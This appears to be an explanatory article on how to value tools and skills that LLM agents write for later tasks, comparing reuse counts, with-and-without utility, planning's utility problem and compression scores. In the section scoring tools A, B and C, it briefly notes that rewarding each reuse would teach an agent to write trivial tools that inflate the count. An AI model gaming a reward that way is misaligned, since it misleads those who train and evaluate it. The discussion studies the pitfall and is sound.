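# Measuring the value of agent-made tools by later reuse and by gains on held-out tasks

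## Tools that agents make for later tasks, and what it means for one to be valuable

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy to reach a goal. The agents discussed here consist of a large language model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. These agents can write code, and some keep part of it for later. A tool is a piece of code, or a proved lemma in mathematics, that an agent writes and can call again by name. The agent keeps its tools in a library. Reuse means that the agent uses a tool in a task other than the one it made the tool for.

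Researchers more often use the term "skill", which is broader than "tool". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, and counts written instructions and folders of files as well as functions. But usage varies, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use "tool" only for ready-made single operations, such as a web search. They call anything with several steps and its own conditions of use a skill.

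Agents keep either one because a language model by itself does not carry procedures from one task to the next. Jiang and colleagues write that a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times approaches the next one as if it were new, because what it worked out disappears with the context window (the text the model can read while it works). With a library, the agent can work out a procedure once and reuse it.

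### How an agent makes, keeps and finds a tool

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes Python code to operate AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Many tasks involve Spotify and so begin with a login. An ordinary agent takes the password from a stored list and passes it, with the user's email address, to Spotify's login command. The agent with a library puts the same steps into a function, `spotify_login(email)`, adds a short description of what it does, and calls it immediately. If the call runs without error, the agent saves the function to the library. If it fails, the agent repairs the function and tries again. At this stage, the agent checks only that the code runs, not whether the function will be needed again.

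When a later task arrives, the system selects some functions from the library and places them in the model's context, and the model can then log in with a single line of code. The agent's success depends on which functions the system selects. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues showed the agent only functions from the same scenario, a set of three tasks with similar instructions. This requires labels that real users would not supply, so the researchers also tested automatic search. The same trained agent solved all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios with the labels, 60.1% when the system matched tasks by shared pairs of words, and 56.0% when the system compared the new task with each stored function and took the five closest.

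Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes another arrangement, which the company has since published as an open standard. Each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill. It opens the instructions when a task seems to call for them, and it can run a script without reading its text. People write many of these skills, though Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate their own. The descriptions stay loaded but are short, at about 100 tokens per skill according to the documentation for software company Solace's agent platform. A token is a word or part of a word, and language model use is usually priced by the token.

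### What a score for the present task leaves out

Suppose two agents solve the same Spotify task, one with a dozen throwaway commands and the other by first writing three general functions. Both get full marks. The second agent probably did more work, but its functions could reduce the work needed for the next twenty tasks. A score for this task alone doesn't measure that benefit.

Accuracy over a whole benchmark does not show how much an agent relied on its tools. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) point out in *Library Learning Doesn't* that a weak model may gain nothing from an excellent library, while a strong model can ignore a useless library and solve the tasks from first principles. Some systems with good published accuracy turned out to barely reuse their tools.

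The omission does more harm when the score is also the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *SPS* (2026) counts among the most widely used algorithms for training language models this way. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times; *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 attempts per question. The algorithm then computes each attempt's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO avoids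 this by using the group average instead. However, if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes.

We can calculate how this affects tool-making using eight attempts at one task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent writes a reusable function along the way in four attempts and solves the task directly in the other four.

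- If all eight succeed, all advantages are zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages the functions.
- If one function-writing attempt fails, say because the more general code had a bug, the average reward is 7/8. Each success then has an advantage of +1/8 and the failure has −7/8 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which does not change the signs). The function-writing attempts add up to 3/8 − 7/8 = −1/2 and the direct ones to +1/2.

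In the second case, training moves the model away from writing functions, no matter how much they would have helped with later tasks. A penalty for long answers would also discourage writing them, since general code usually takes more tokens than a quick fix.

A reward for the present task can still reinforce the habit of writing functions, because writing a function can help with that task. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which making tools improved results even without a library, by forcing the model to reason more abstractly. But such a reward does not favor functions that later tasks will need over ones they will not. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the quality of a stored function often shows only over several tasks, whereas the usual reward covers one.

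### A definition of value

What a tool is worth has to be defined over the tasks that come after it. The value of a tool is the difference it makes to later tasks, minus the costs of making, storing, finding and reading it:

value = (sum over later tasks of: result with the tool − result without it) − (making + storing + finding + reading)

Recent evaluations of skills use the first half of this definition. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill's utility as the difference in pass rate between runs with and without it, on the same tasks and with the same model and harness. Based on its results, *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a skill's utility as the gap between the behaviour it brings about and what the agent would do without it.

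In one of their cases, a skill for testing software with a program called vitest raised the share of passed checks by 41 percentage points for one combination of model and harness. That agent installed the necessary software in only four of ten tasks without the skill, and in all ten with it. Three other combinations already installed the software in nine or ten of the ten tasks, and the skill had no consistent benefit for them. So a tool's value depends on which agent uses it and on the particular series of later tasks, and it can disappear when a better model replaces the old one.

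The costs in the second half need some explanation.

*Making* covers the tokens and test runs used to build a tool. Strictly, it should include only those beyond what the first task would have needed without the tool, but that baseline is seldom known.

*Storing* covers keeping a tool's description in every prompt and maintaining the tool. *SkillOps* (2026) treats a library as long-lived software that accumulates "skill technical debt", such as redundant or incompatible entries and missing checks.

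*Finding* is the cost of searching the library, including the cost of coming back with the wrong tool.

*Reading* a tool puts its text into the context, which uses tokens and can reduce accuracy. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) gave coding agents either a relevant skill or an irrelevant one of equal length. For two of the four models tested, the irrelevant skill reproduced most or all of the accuracy loss seen with the relevant one.

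A growing store of knowledge can take more time to search than it saves. Researchers in automated planning observed this long ago and called it the "utility problem".

The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh success against token use. A tool may improve one while worsening the other, so anyone who wants to combine them into a single number must decide how many tokens one more solved task is worth, which no experiment can determine.

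### Use, help and cost

Much of the confusion in scoring tools comes from conflating whether the agent calls a tool, whether the tool helps, and whether it helps enough to justify the resources it takes.

A call shows only that the agent used the tool. Han and colleagues tested 98 public skills for software engineering, on ten tasks each and with four combinations of model and harness. Their set-up loaded the skill in every run assigned to use it. They found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, and the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without a skill and 76.9% with one. With ten tasks per skill, the test could miss a modest effect, but in 69% of the paired runs the score was exactly the same with and without the skill.

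Some skills did harm because the agent followed them. In one task, the instructions named the folder for four new files. A skill for that kind of file contained a template with a different folder in its first line. The agent copied the template, and the share of passed checks dropped from 100% to 12.5%. A count of uses would record this as a success for the skill. In principle, a count could also miss a tool that helped, because an agent may read a stored lemma and imitate its method without ever calling it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this possibility indirect reuse.

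A tool can help an agent solve more tasks or solve them with less work. Wang and colleagues ran their trained agent once with its library and once with an empty one. With its library, the agent solved about the same share of individual tasks (72.0% against 71.4%), but it needed 12.1 steps per task instead of 16.0 and generated about 1,475 tokens instead of 1,937. Measuring only the success rate on individual tasks would have missed this reduction in work.

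Those token figures still don't settle whether the library was worthwhile, because they count what the model generated, including the functions it wrote, but not what it read, including the stored functions. That omission can matter a lot. When Yang and Fan put 31 public web-development skills into the prompts of agents working on matching projects, total token use rose by 72% to 394%, depending on the model. The skill improved results in only 17% to 36% of the pairings of skill and project, and average success fell slightly for all four models. The 394% figure is inflated because that model's runs without a skill often failed early and so used few tokens. The experiment also put each skill's full instructions into the prompt, which uses more tokens than loading descriptions and opening the rest on demand. Still, it shows why improving some tasks is not enough when the added text uses tokens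 in every prompt.

These two experiments tested published skills, not tools that the agents had made for themselves. The evidence for self-made tools is, if anything, less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills. Skills curated by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills written by the models lowered them by 1.3 points.

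### Three tools and a hundred tasks

We can compare the scores using a single invented example, in which an agent has three tools in its library and faces 100 later tasks.

Tool A is a one-line wrapper around a standard command for formatting dates. The agent calls it in 60 of the 100 tasks, but it doesn't change the outcome of any of them, because the agent could have typed the standard command itself. Each call saves 5 tokens, and making the tool took 200.

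Tool B extracts the amounts, dates and names from invoices. The agent calls it in only 8 tasks and solves 7 of them, compared with the 3 it would have solved without the tool. Each call saves 3,000 tokens. Making the tool took 20,000 tokens because invoices come in many layouts and the agent had to test the code on several.

Tool C is code that the agent wrote for one earlier task, at a cost of 10,000 tokens. The agent never calls it again.

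| | Tool A: date wrapper | Tool B: invoice parser | Tool C: single-task code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later tasks in which the agent calls it | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Solved with it, among those tasks | same as without | 7 | – |
| Solved without it, among those tasks | same as with | 3 | – |
| Tokens saved per call | 5 | 3,000 | – |
| Tokens spent on making it | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens its description adds to every task | 50 | 50 | 50 |

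The 100 tasks exclude those for which the agent first made the tools, so every call in the table is a reuse. The agent calls a tool at most once per task, and the saving per call is net of the tokens used to read and call the tool. Searching the library uses no tokens beyond the tool descriptions, which are 50 tokens each, half of Solace's figure for real ones. In tasks where the agent does not call a tool, the tool's only effect is to add those 50 tokens, which is less harm than the experiment with irrelevant text would suggest.

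## Counting how often a tool is reused

The simplest score for a tool is the number of later tasks in which the agent uses it. Researchers can compute it from logs without running the agent again, so it takes less compute than any score that requires comparing runs. But the score depends on several decisions about what to count, and research groups have made them differently.

### From the log to the count

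For each task, the log has to record which tools the library held before the task began, which of them the agent called, which new ones it wrote, and whether its answer was correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) describes a benchmark that saves all of this in one record per task. Logging which tools the system showed the agent also helps, because an agent can't call a tool it never saw.

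The next decision is what counts as a use. A function is normally counted as used when a call to it runs. For a written skill, *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) requires a command that returns at least part of the skill's instruction file. It excludes commands that end in an error, and it counts a skill loaded twice in one run only once. Counting once per task makes sense for functions too, since a function inside a loop may run a thousand times in a single task.

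Some apparent uses are worth leaving out of the count. TroVE, a system that writes Python functions for math and table problems, also stores import statements such as `import math`. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ignored these in their 2024 count, because a model would write such a line anyway and nobody can tell whether it came from the library. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) also removed solutions in which the model wrote a stored function out again instead of importing it.

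An agent's use of a tool on the task it made the tool for does not count as reuse, so a lemma that appears in n + 1 proofs has n reuses. Without this rule, an agent that writes one throwaway function per task would seem to reuse its whole library, when in Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' view it is only using more computation on each task. If the agent builds its library on separate training problems, every use on a test problem is a reuse.

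The log must also separate the agent's own tools from those the researchers supplied. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark, each session starts with some supplied functions, and calls to these count as reuse. As a result, two of the five set-ups they tested recorded 27 and 36 reuses without ever writing a function.

Finally, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count only correct solutions, because reuse in a wrong answer cannot explain a gain in accuracy. This can exclude most reuses. In one of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's set-ups, where the agent wrote each function once and never tested it, 36 of its 54 reuses were in tasks it failed. Even a correct answer does not prove the tool is sound. When the researchers ran 222 agent-made tools on new inputs for the same job, 215 passed none of the tests.

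### Ratios

A raw count grows with the number of tasks and tools, so researchers often report ratios as well.

One measure of reuse is the share of tasks in which the agent uses any stored tool. *LAGO* (2026) reports a related measure for a system that delegates parts of a task to routines called options, which it either takes from a library or creates. Over 150 tasks, the system took 276 options from the library and created 51, a reuse rate of 84.4%. But the library held 123 options at the start of the run, so the rate could be high from the first task. According to *LAGO*, this rate measures retrieval activity, not the causal value of what the system retrieves.

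Another measure is the share of the library that the agent ever reuses. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, let two models write and keep scripts while working through 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. Opus 4.8 made 32 scripts and reused 14 of them in later tasks, while GPT-5.5 made ten and reused all ten. Even so, GPT-5.5 showed no clear benefit. It averaged 45.9% when it could keep scripts and 44.6% with an ordinary command line, a difference well within the margin of error, and it used about 30% more tokens when it could keep scripts.

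An average over the library can also hide the fact that a few tools are used often while many go unused, so the distribution of uses per tool is more informative. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) plots this distribution for scientific problems. Most tools from the comparison methods were used only once or twice, while many from the paper's own system were used at least 10 times, and some more than 50.

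The success rate among tasks that use a tool mostly reflects which tasks those are, though it looks closer to a measure of value. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment, between 25% and 38% of reuses coincided with a correct answer. The two set-ups that made no tools had rates of 25% and 33%, the same as two of the three that did. An agent may also use its tools mainly on easy tasks, which would raise the rate, or mainly when it is stuck, which would lower it, even if the tools stayed the same.

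### Direct and soft reuse

Direct reuse means that a later solution contains the tool itself or a call to it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues check lemmas for this in two ways. *Verbatim reuse* requires the lemma's whole text to appear in more than one solution. *Reuse by name* requires only the lemma's name to appear, so it still counts a lemma whose spacing or comments the model has changed.

*Soft reuse* covers imitation, in which the model adapts a stored lemma instead of calling it. To measure how much of a lemma L survives in a proof P, the researchers split both into tokens (here, pieces of text between spaces) and compute

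soft use(L, P) = length of the longest common subsequence of L and P ÷ length of L

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a lemma has 50 tokens and 40 of them appear in the proof in the same order, the score is 0.8. Additional text in the proof does not lower the score, since a proof normally contains more than one lemma. The researchers count a solved task as showing soft use if at least one lemma that the system supplied reaches a threshold score, and soft reuse if the same lemma also reaches it in another solved task.

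The score needs some calibration. For one competition problem about sums of powers, a lemma that the model copied almost exactly scored 0.96. Two lemmas that only rewrote k¹² as (k⁶)² scored about 0.7, and a lemma about a function that does not appear in the problem still scored 0.38. Formal proofs share a lot of standard phrasing, so low scores are weak evidence of reuse. Short lemmas also tend to score higher. The researchers therefore compared the supplied lemmas with two control groups: lemmas from the same library that the system had not supplied, and unrelated lemmas written by people.

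### Reuse in LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover writes these proofs with the help of lemmas stored in a library, and its evolver proves and revises lemmas for that library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the system's published logs in 2024 and found that it had learned over 20,000 lemmas and had given 1,233 of them (about 6%) to the prover in successful attempts. Of these 1,233, one appeared verbatim in a second solution, and none in a third. Searching by name raised the number of reused lemmas to six, each reused once. The logs do not show whether the evolver used old lemmas to build new ones.

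The original system ran on GPT-3.5, and a stronger model might have made better use of the library. For the 2026 study, the researchers ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models. Their figures add up to 1,583 lemmas supplied in 486 successful attempts. The prover used 346 of these lemmas by name at least once, but only four in more than one proof. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) traced one of the four, a false positive, to a faulty proof step that a repair program had replaced before the final check.

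The models could use a lemma they were given, but the lemmas rarely fitted a second problem. Counting imitation as reuse gives much the same result. As the similarity threshold rises, the share of solved tasks with soft reuse falls to about zero by 0.7, while 30% to 40% of tasks still show soft use at that point. Lemmas supplied to the prover were no more likely to have soft reuse than lemmas it never saw. A comparison of tokens could miss looser borrowing of ideas, so the researchers also compared meanings, using a model that converts texts into vectors. Lemmas typically resembled one proof closely and the next closest much less. In a separate test, LEGO-Prover did about as well when lemmas could not pass between problems.

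TroVE shows how much the counting rules matter. It attempts each question 15 times, five times without the library, five times by writing a new function and five times using functions from the library. In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on the 3,201 test questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. It kept 15 functions, but its correct solutions reused them only three times, `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice.

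The tables in the 2026 study add up to 321 reuses for the same system, model and questions. They sum three runs, each with its own library, and count every correct attempt that uses the library, so one question can add up to 15 to a function's total. These counting choices probably explain much of the difference, though the system also happened to learn more useful functions in the later runs, such as one for greatest common divisors.

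Reuse counts are far higher on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, TroVE reused `sum_column` 2,326 times in correct attempts, `rate_of_change` 2,230 times and `mode` 1,447 times. This is clearly direct reuse, but adding up a column takes only a short line of ordinary Python, and TroVE solved fewer of these problems than the same model did with plain prompting.

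AgentOptimizer has the strongest claim to real reuse among the three. It develops functions on 20 training problems and then offers them to the agent as tools on 80 test problems. Over three runs with GPT-4o, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found 89 reuses in 148 correct solutions on precalculus and 44 in 154 on geometry. The most popular functions were the most general. `execute_math_code` was reused 21 times in a single run, whereas functions for the area of a triangle or the volume of a cone were reused once each. Since the agent without a library could already run any Python code, a function that evaluates an expression added little, and the agent with the library was no more accurate.

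### Reuse in VeriBase

A more recent library gives better results. *VERIBASE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for software verification, where a model must write a program and prove that it meets its specification. Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, checks the proof. VeriBase first solved 3,835 of 4,191 practice tasks. It then rewrote the solutions into more general functions and theorems. For example, it turned a function that sorts numbers by their last digit into one that sorts anything by any key. After it merged overlapping functions and theorems, the library held 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems.

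The researchers gave three models this library, along with a smaller one built for each of three benchmarks, and examined the 661 successful solutions. Of these, 117 referred to library code and 173 to library theorems, including 83 that used a piece of code together with its own theorems. So between 26% and 31% of the successful solutions contain a counted reference to library code or theorems.

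The researchers count a reference only if the solution gives the full name of the library item, and they exclude comments, import lines, the given specification and anything the solution defines for itself. They miss abbreviated names and cases in which one of Lean's automatic proof commands applies a library theorem without naming it, so the true share is probably higher. Since the library came from other tasks, they have no first use to subtract.

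In one example of reuse, VeriBase had taken a function for the largest element of a list, and two theorems about it, from a task about chairs in a waiting room. The model GLM 5.2 later used all three to prove a program about covering intervals correct. It finished in 213 seconds, whereas without the library it had run out of time after half an hour. Zhang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about typical reuse.

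The contrast between VeriBase and LEGO-Prover cannot be attributed to VeriBase's method alone, because VeriBase also uses newer models and different, probably more repetitive tasks. The comparison does show that language models can build a library of lemmas that later proofs use directly.

### What changes a count without changing the tool

The expected number of successful reuses is a product:

expected reuses = later tasks × share of them that the tool fits × share of those in which the system finds it × share of those in which the agent calls it × share of those that the agent solves

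Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks in the invented example involve invoices. The search finds the invoice parser, tool B, in nine of them, and the agent calls it in eight and solves seven. A worse search that found the parser in only four tasks would cut the reuse count from eight to at most four, even though the parser's code would be the same. The parser's value depends on the agent's success rate without it, which is not one of the factors in the count.

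The retriever, the part of the system that searches the library, sets an upper limit on reuse. In LEGO-Prover, some tasks received no lemma that any other task also received, so the prover could not reuse a lemma on those tasks, however good the library was. The soft-reuse curve shows this limit at a threshold of zero, where it is still below 100% even though every supplied lemma counts as used.

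Prompts also affect how often tools are reused. Mak and colleagues' prompts encouraged the agent to write reusable scripts and call them later, and a third of TroVE's attempts are set up to draw on the library. Lee and colleagues plan to measure how strongly such instructions affect skill use by comparing no instruction with "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills" and an order to use one skill by name. They will repeat the comparison with only irrelevant skills available, to see whether pressure to use skills leads to pointless calls.

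Their experiment will also vary the wording of the task, the detail in a skill's name and description, and the number of skills available, from 1 to 140. It will include 20,400 runs with two models in four harnesses. They have published the plan but have no results yet. They will count a run in which the agent loads the skill the same way whether it then does the job well or badly, and Lee and colleagues state that loading a skill does not measure better work.

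A model's readiness to use what it has is one of the largest influences on reuse counts, and results on it already exist. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave seven combinations of harness and model the same 83 published skills, without telling the agents to use them. The agents had to find 120 known security flaws in 40 audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

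| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent loaded a skill (of 40) | Different skills loaded (of 83) | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 27 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 2 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 2 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
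| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 32 | 29 |

Within Codex, replacing GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered the number of audits that loaded a skill from 40 to zero. Judged by use, the same 83 skills would have seemed popular or worthless depending on the model. Gao and colleagues conclude that failure to load skills is the main obstacle to benefiting from them. GPT-5.5's result fits that conclusion better than the others do. The number of flaws found still changed by −3 to +2 in the three combinations that never loaded a skill, presumably through chance or because the skills' descriptions were in the prompt. GLM-5.1 found five more flaws after loading skills in only three audits.

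Models can also overuse tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple problems, which should rarely require them. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers called tools considerably more often than other open models. Such a model would increase a library's reuse count even if the library had not improved.

Reuse counts also depend on how repetitive the tasks are. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected in 2024 that its questions are too diverse for shared functions, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what they have in common. TabMWP's questions repeatedly require sums, means and modes. VeriBase's tasks are somewhere in between, with more than half of its library about lists. Counts from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared, and even a ranking within one library depends on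 the mix of tasks.

### Filtering out trivial tools

Much of the reuse in TroVE is trivial, meaning that the agent could have managed almost as easily without the tool. An obvious remedy is to count only tools above a certain complexity. Common measures of complexity are the length of the code, the depth of its syntax tree (how many layers of expressions are nested) and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. A function without branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and each `if` adds one. TroVE's functions averaged 1.42 with Llama 3.1, and 1.10 on TabMWP, so most had no branches.

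Complexity is useful for describing a whole library, but it can easily mislead when used to filter single tools. One TroVE function that tests whether a number is a multiple of 12 has a complexity of 2 because it uses an unnecessary `if` and `else`. An AgentOptimizer function that computes a cone's volume and lateral surface area has no branches, so its complexity is 1. A filter that required a complexity of at least 2 would keep the first function and discard the second.

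A lemma's length is no safer a measure of its value than its reuse count, and in one comparison both favour the worse lemma. The only lemma that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found reused verbatim in their own runs states that a^(mn) = (a^m)^n. It is general and useful, and its proof is one line. The only lemma whose name was reused more than once defines f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proves, in several lines, that 5x + 4 = f(x).

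These measures describe the code, whereas triviality depends on what the agent can do without it. VeriBase's filter comes closer to capturing this. It drops a candidate unless similar ones occur in at least three separate practice tasks, which is some evidence that later tasks will need it. A model then compares the remaining candidates with the existing library and skips any that are trivial, tied to one task or already covered. This second step is needed because trivial operations are the most common, so the frequency rule alone would favour them. The step relies on a model's judgement of what is trivial, but it appears to help. When mechanical merging replaced it, GLM 5.2 solved fewer tasks on one benchmark than it did with no library.

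### The count for tools A, B and C

In the invented example, the date wrapper (A) scores 60, the invoice parser (B) scores 8 and the single-task code (C) scores 0. If only correct solutions count, B's score drops to 7 and A's becomes the number of its 60 tasks that the agent solved. The order stays the same unless the agent failed almost all of A's tasks.

This ranking puts A far ahead of B, although A didn't change the outcome of any task and B turned four failures into successes. Rewarding the agent for each reuse would teach it to write more tools like A. The ratios don't fix this problem. The agent reused two of the three tools, and it used some tool in at least 60% of the tasks, mostly because of A. B's success rate of 7 in 8 includes three tasks that the agent would have solved without it.

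A complexity filter might remove A, which is only one line long, but would probably keep C, whose long code took 10,000 tokens to make. C correctly ranks last by reuse count, but its score of zero makes it look harmless because the count doesn't include the tokens used to make and store it.

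## Weighting each reuse by what it saves

In a reuse count, a call that saves 5 tokens counts as much as one that saves 3,000. To estimate a tool's value, one can add up what each use saves and subtract the resources needed to make the tool and keep it available. Researchers in automated planning were making this kind of calculation by the 1980s, because learning sometimes made their programs slower.

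### The utility problem in planning

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, such as the moves that rearrange a pile of blocks. It can store what it learns from solved problems as macros or as control rules. A macro combines several actions into one. For example, a macro in *Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2005) combines fuelling a truck, assigning a driver and driving off. A control rule specifies which options the planner should choose or skip in a given situation.

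Both should shorten later searches, but *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) cites a growing number of demonstrations in which learning made planners slower. This is called the utility problem. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) had already stated that, for learning to succeed, the benefits of applying the knowledge must over time outweigh the effort of testing whether it applies.

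Steven Minton made this condition into a formula for PRODIGY, a planner that learned control rules from its own successes and failures:

utility of a rule = (average saving × frequency of application) − average cost of checking whether the rule applies

The last term counts even when the rule doesn't apply, because the planner has to check its rules at every step of the search. Suppose a rule saves two seconds each time it applies, but applies only once in every thousand checks. It then saves an average of two milliseconds per check. If each check takes three milliseconds, the rule slows the planner down.

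PRODIGY estimated from a single example how much time a rule saved, and credited that amount each time the rule applied. It directly measured the time spent checking whether the rule applied, and deleted the rule if the total checking time exceeded the total saving. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these rules it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, nearly matching hand-written rules. Minton's experiments showed that this speedup depended on deleting the unhelpful rules.

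But the formula is only as good as its estimates. Gratch and DeJong point out that one example may not represent the later problems, and that PRODIGY ignored interactions between rules. For instance, if two rules each steer the planner away from the same dead end, the second adds no saving. These simplifications could leave PRODIGY up to ten times slower than it was before learning.

Solving every problem with and without each rule would give a better estimate, but Gratch and DeJong considered this too computationally demanding. Their system, COMPOSER, instead records where a candidate rule would have applied, without letting it affect the search. It then uses the log to calculate how much search time the rule would have saved, and subtracts the time spent checking the rule. COMPOSER adopts a rule only when its average net saving is positive at a chosen confidence level, which was 90% in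 the experiments. After adopting a rule, it discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, because their value may depend on the new rule.

COMPOSER did better than all the other methods in each of the three domains tested. In one domain, where PRODIGY's method had produced harmful rules, COMPOSER adopted no rules.

This shortcut doesn't work for language models. COMPOSER can calculate how much time a rule would have saved because a planner's log contains the dead ends it explored. An agent's log doesn't show how the run would have gone with a function the model didn't have, so the saving per call has to come from a rough estimate or additional runs.

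### Why a useful shortcut can slow a planner down

For macros, researchers can define utility directly in terms of search cost, the number of actions that the planner tries before it finds a solution:

utility of a set of macros = expected search cost without the macros − expected search cost with them

The expectation is over the problems the planner will face, so the definition includes the harm a macro does on problems where it doesn't help. This harm can be large because each macro adds an option at every step.

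Suppose a planner has four possible actions at each step and needs 12 steps to reach the goal. If it tries every sequence of that length, it examines up to 4¹², or about 17 million. A macro that replaces four of those actions shortens the solution to nine steps but gives the planner five options at each step. There are then 5⁹ sequences, or about 2 million, on a problem where the macro helps, and 5¹², or about 244 million, on one where it doesn't. The macro would have to help on about 94% of problems to keep the average number of sequences from rising.

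Tadepalli and Natarajan, in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, report a theorem to the same effect for programs that prove statements from rules. Adding one redundant rule can make a proof take exponentially longer, even if the rule takes only constant time to test. But they also report an example in which one redundant rule made proofs exponentially faster by removing the need to backtrack. The effect also depends on how the planner searches. If it follows the most promising option and rarely turns back, a macro adds only one more option to check at each step.

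Planners therefore need to be selective about macros. Botea and colleagues' system generates candidate macros, tries them on training problems and keeps the most effective ones. Counting how often each macro appears in the solutions is a way to rank them that takes little computation. This count is less misleading for macros than for an agent's functions, because a macro joins at least two actions and so saves at least one step each time the planner uses it. But the count still omits the extra search a macro causes on problems whose solutions don't use it.

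A language model doesn't try every sequence of tools, so a new tool doesn't multiply its work in this way. The closest equivalent to checking a rule is reading a tool's description. If each description takes 50 tokens, a library of 200 tools adds 10,000 tokens to every task, whether or not the agent calls any of them. A retriever that shows the model only a few tools adds fewer tokens, but it may leave out the one the task needs. A longer list also gives the model more chances to choose the wrong tool, which can make it fail the task.

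### Scoring a library by how much it compresses

Another way to weight each use is by the amount of code it replaces. On this view, a library is good if the library and the programs rewritten to use it are together shorter than the original programs. This comes from the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the explanation that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

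For a single tool, let s be the number of tokens in its body, c the number of tokens in a call to it, and n the number of times the programs use it, including its use in the task the agent made it for.

- Without the tool, the programs contain the body n times, which takes ns tokens.
- With the tool, the library contains the body once and the programs contain n calls, which takes s + nc tokens.

The difference is the saving:

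saving = ns − (s + nc) = n(s − c) − s

A date wrapper with a body of 4 tokens and a call of 3 tokens saves 60 × (4 − 3) − 4 = 56 tokens over 60 uses. An invoice parser with a body of 400 tokens and a call of 5 tokens saves 8 × (400 − 5) − 400 = 2,760 tokens over 8 uses. Although the wrapper has more than seven times as many uses, the parser scores almost fifty times higher on compression.

Compression discounts trivial reuse because a trivial tool's body is usually about as short as the call that replaces it. If the two are the same length, reusing the tool saves nothing, however often it is called. When the body is much longer than the call, the saving is close to (n − 1) × s, where n − 1 is the number of reuses and s is the length of the tool.

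Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, describe how systems such as DreamCoder and Stitch use compression to build libraries. These systems collect the programs that solved earlier tasks, look for parts that recur, and turn the parts that save the most into functions. The study itself scores a library with a simpler formula than the one above:

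compression utility = sum over tools of (size of the tool × number of programs that contain it)

A program does not count towards a tool's score if the tool appears there only as part of a larger tool, since that would count the same saving twice. The formula subtracts nothing for the calls or the library, so a tool that appears in only one program still gets a positive score. The researchers kept the library from growing without limit by fixing the number of tools their compression algorithm could add per task.

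Even with this simple score, finding the best tool is hard, because a longer pattern saves more per use but fits fewer programs. In one of the study's examples, a pattern that fixes two symbols fits two of three programs and scores 4, while a pattern that fixes one symbol fits all three and scores 3. The researchers prove that choosing the best single pattern is NP-complete even when programs are flat lists of symbols, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

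Compression takes little compute to measure once the programs exist, and SkillOS, a system that trains a model to maintain a library, includes a compression term in its reward. But program length is a poor proxy for several things that matter for an agent.

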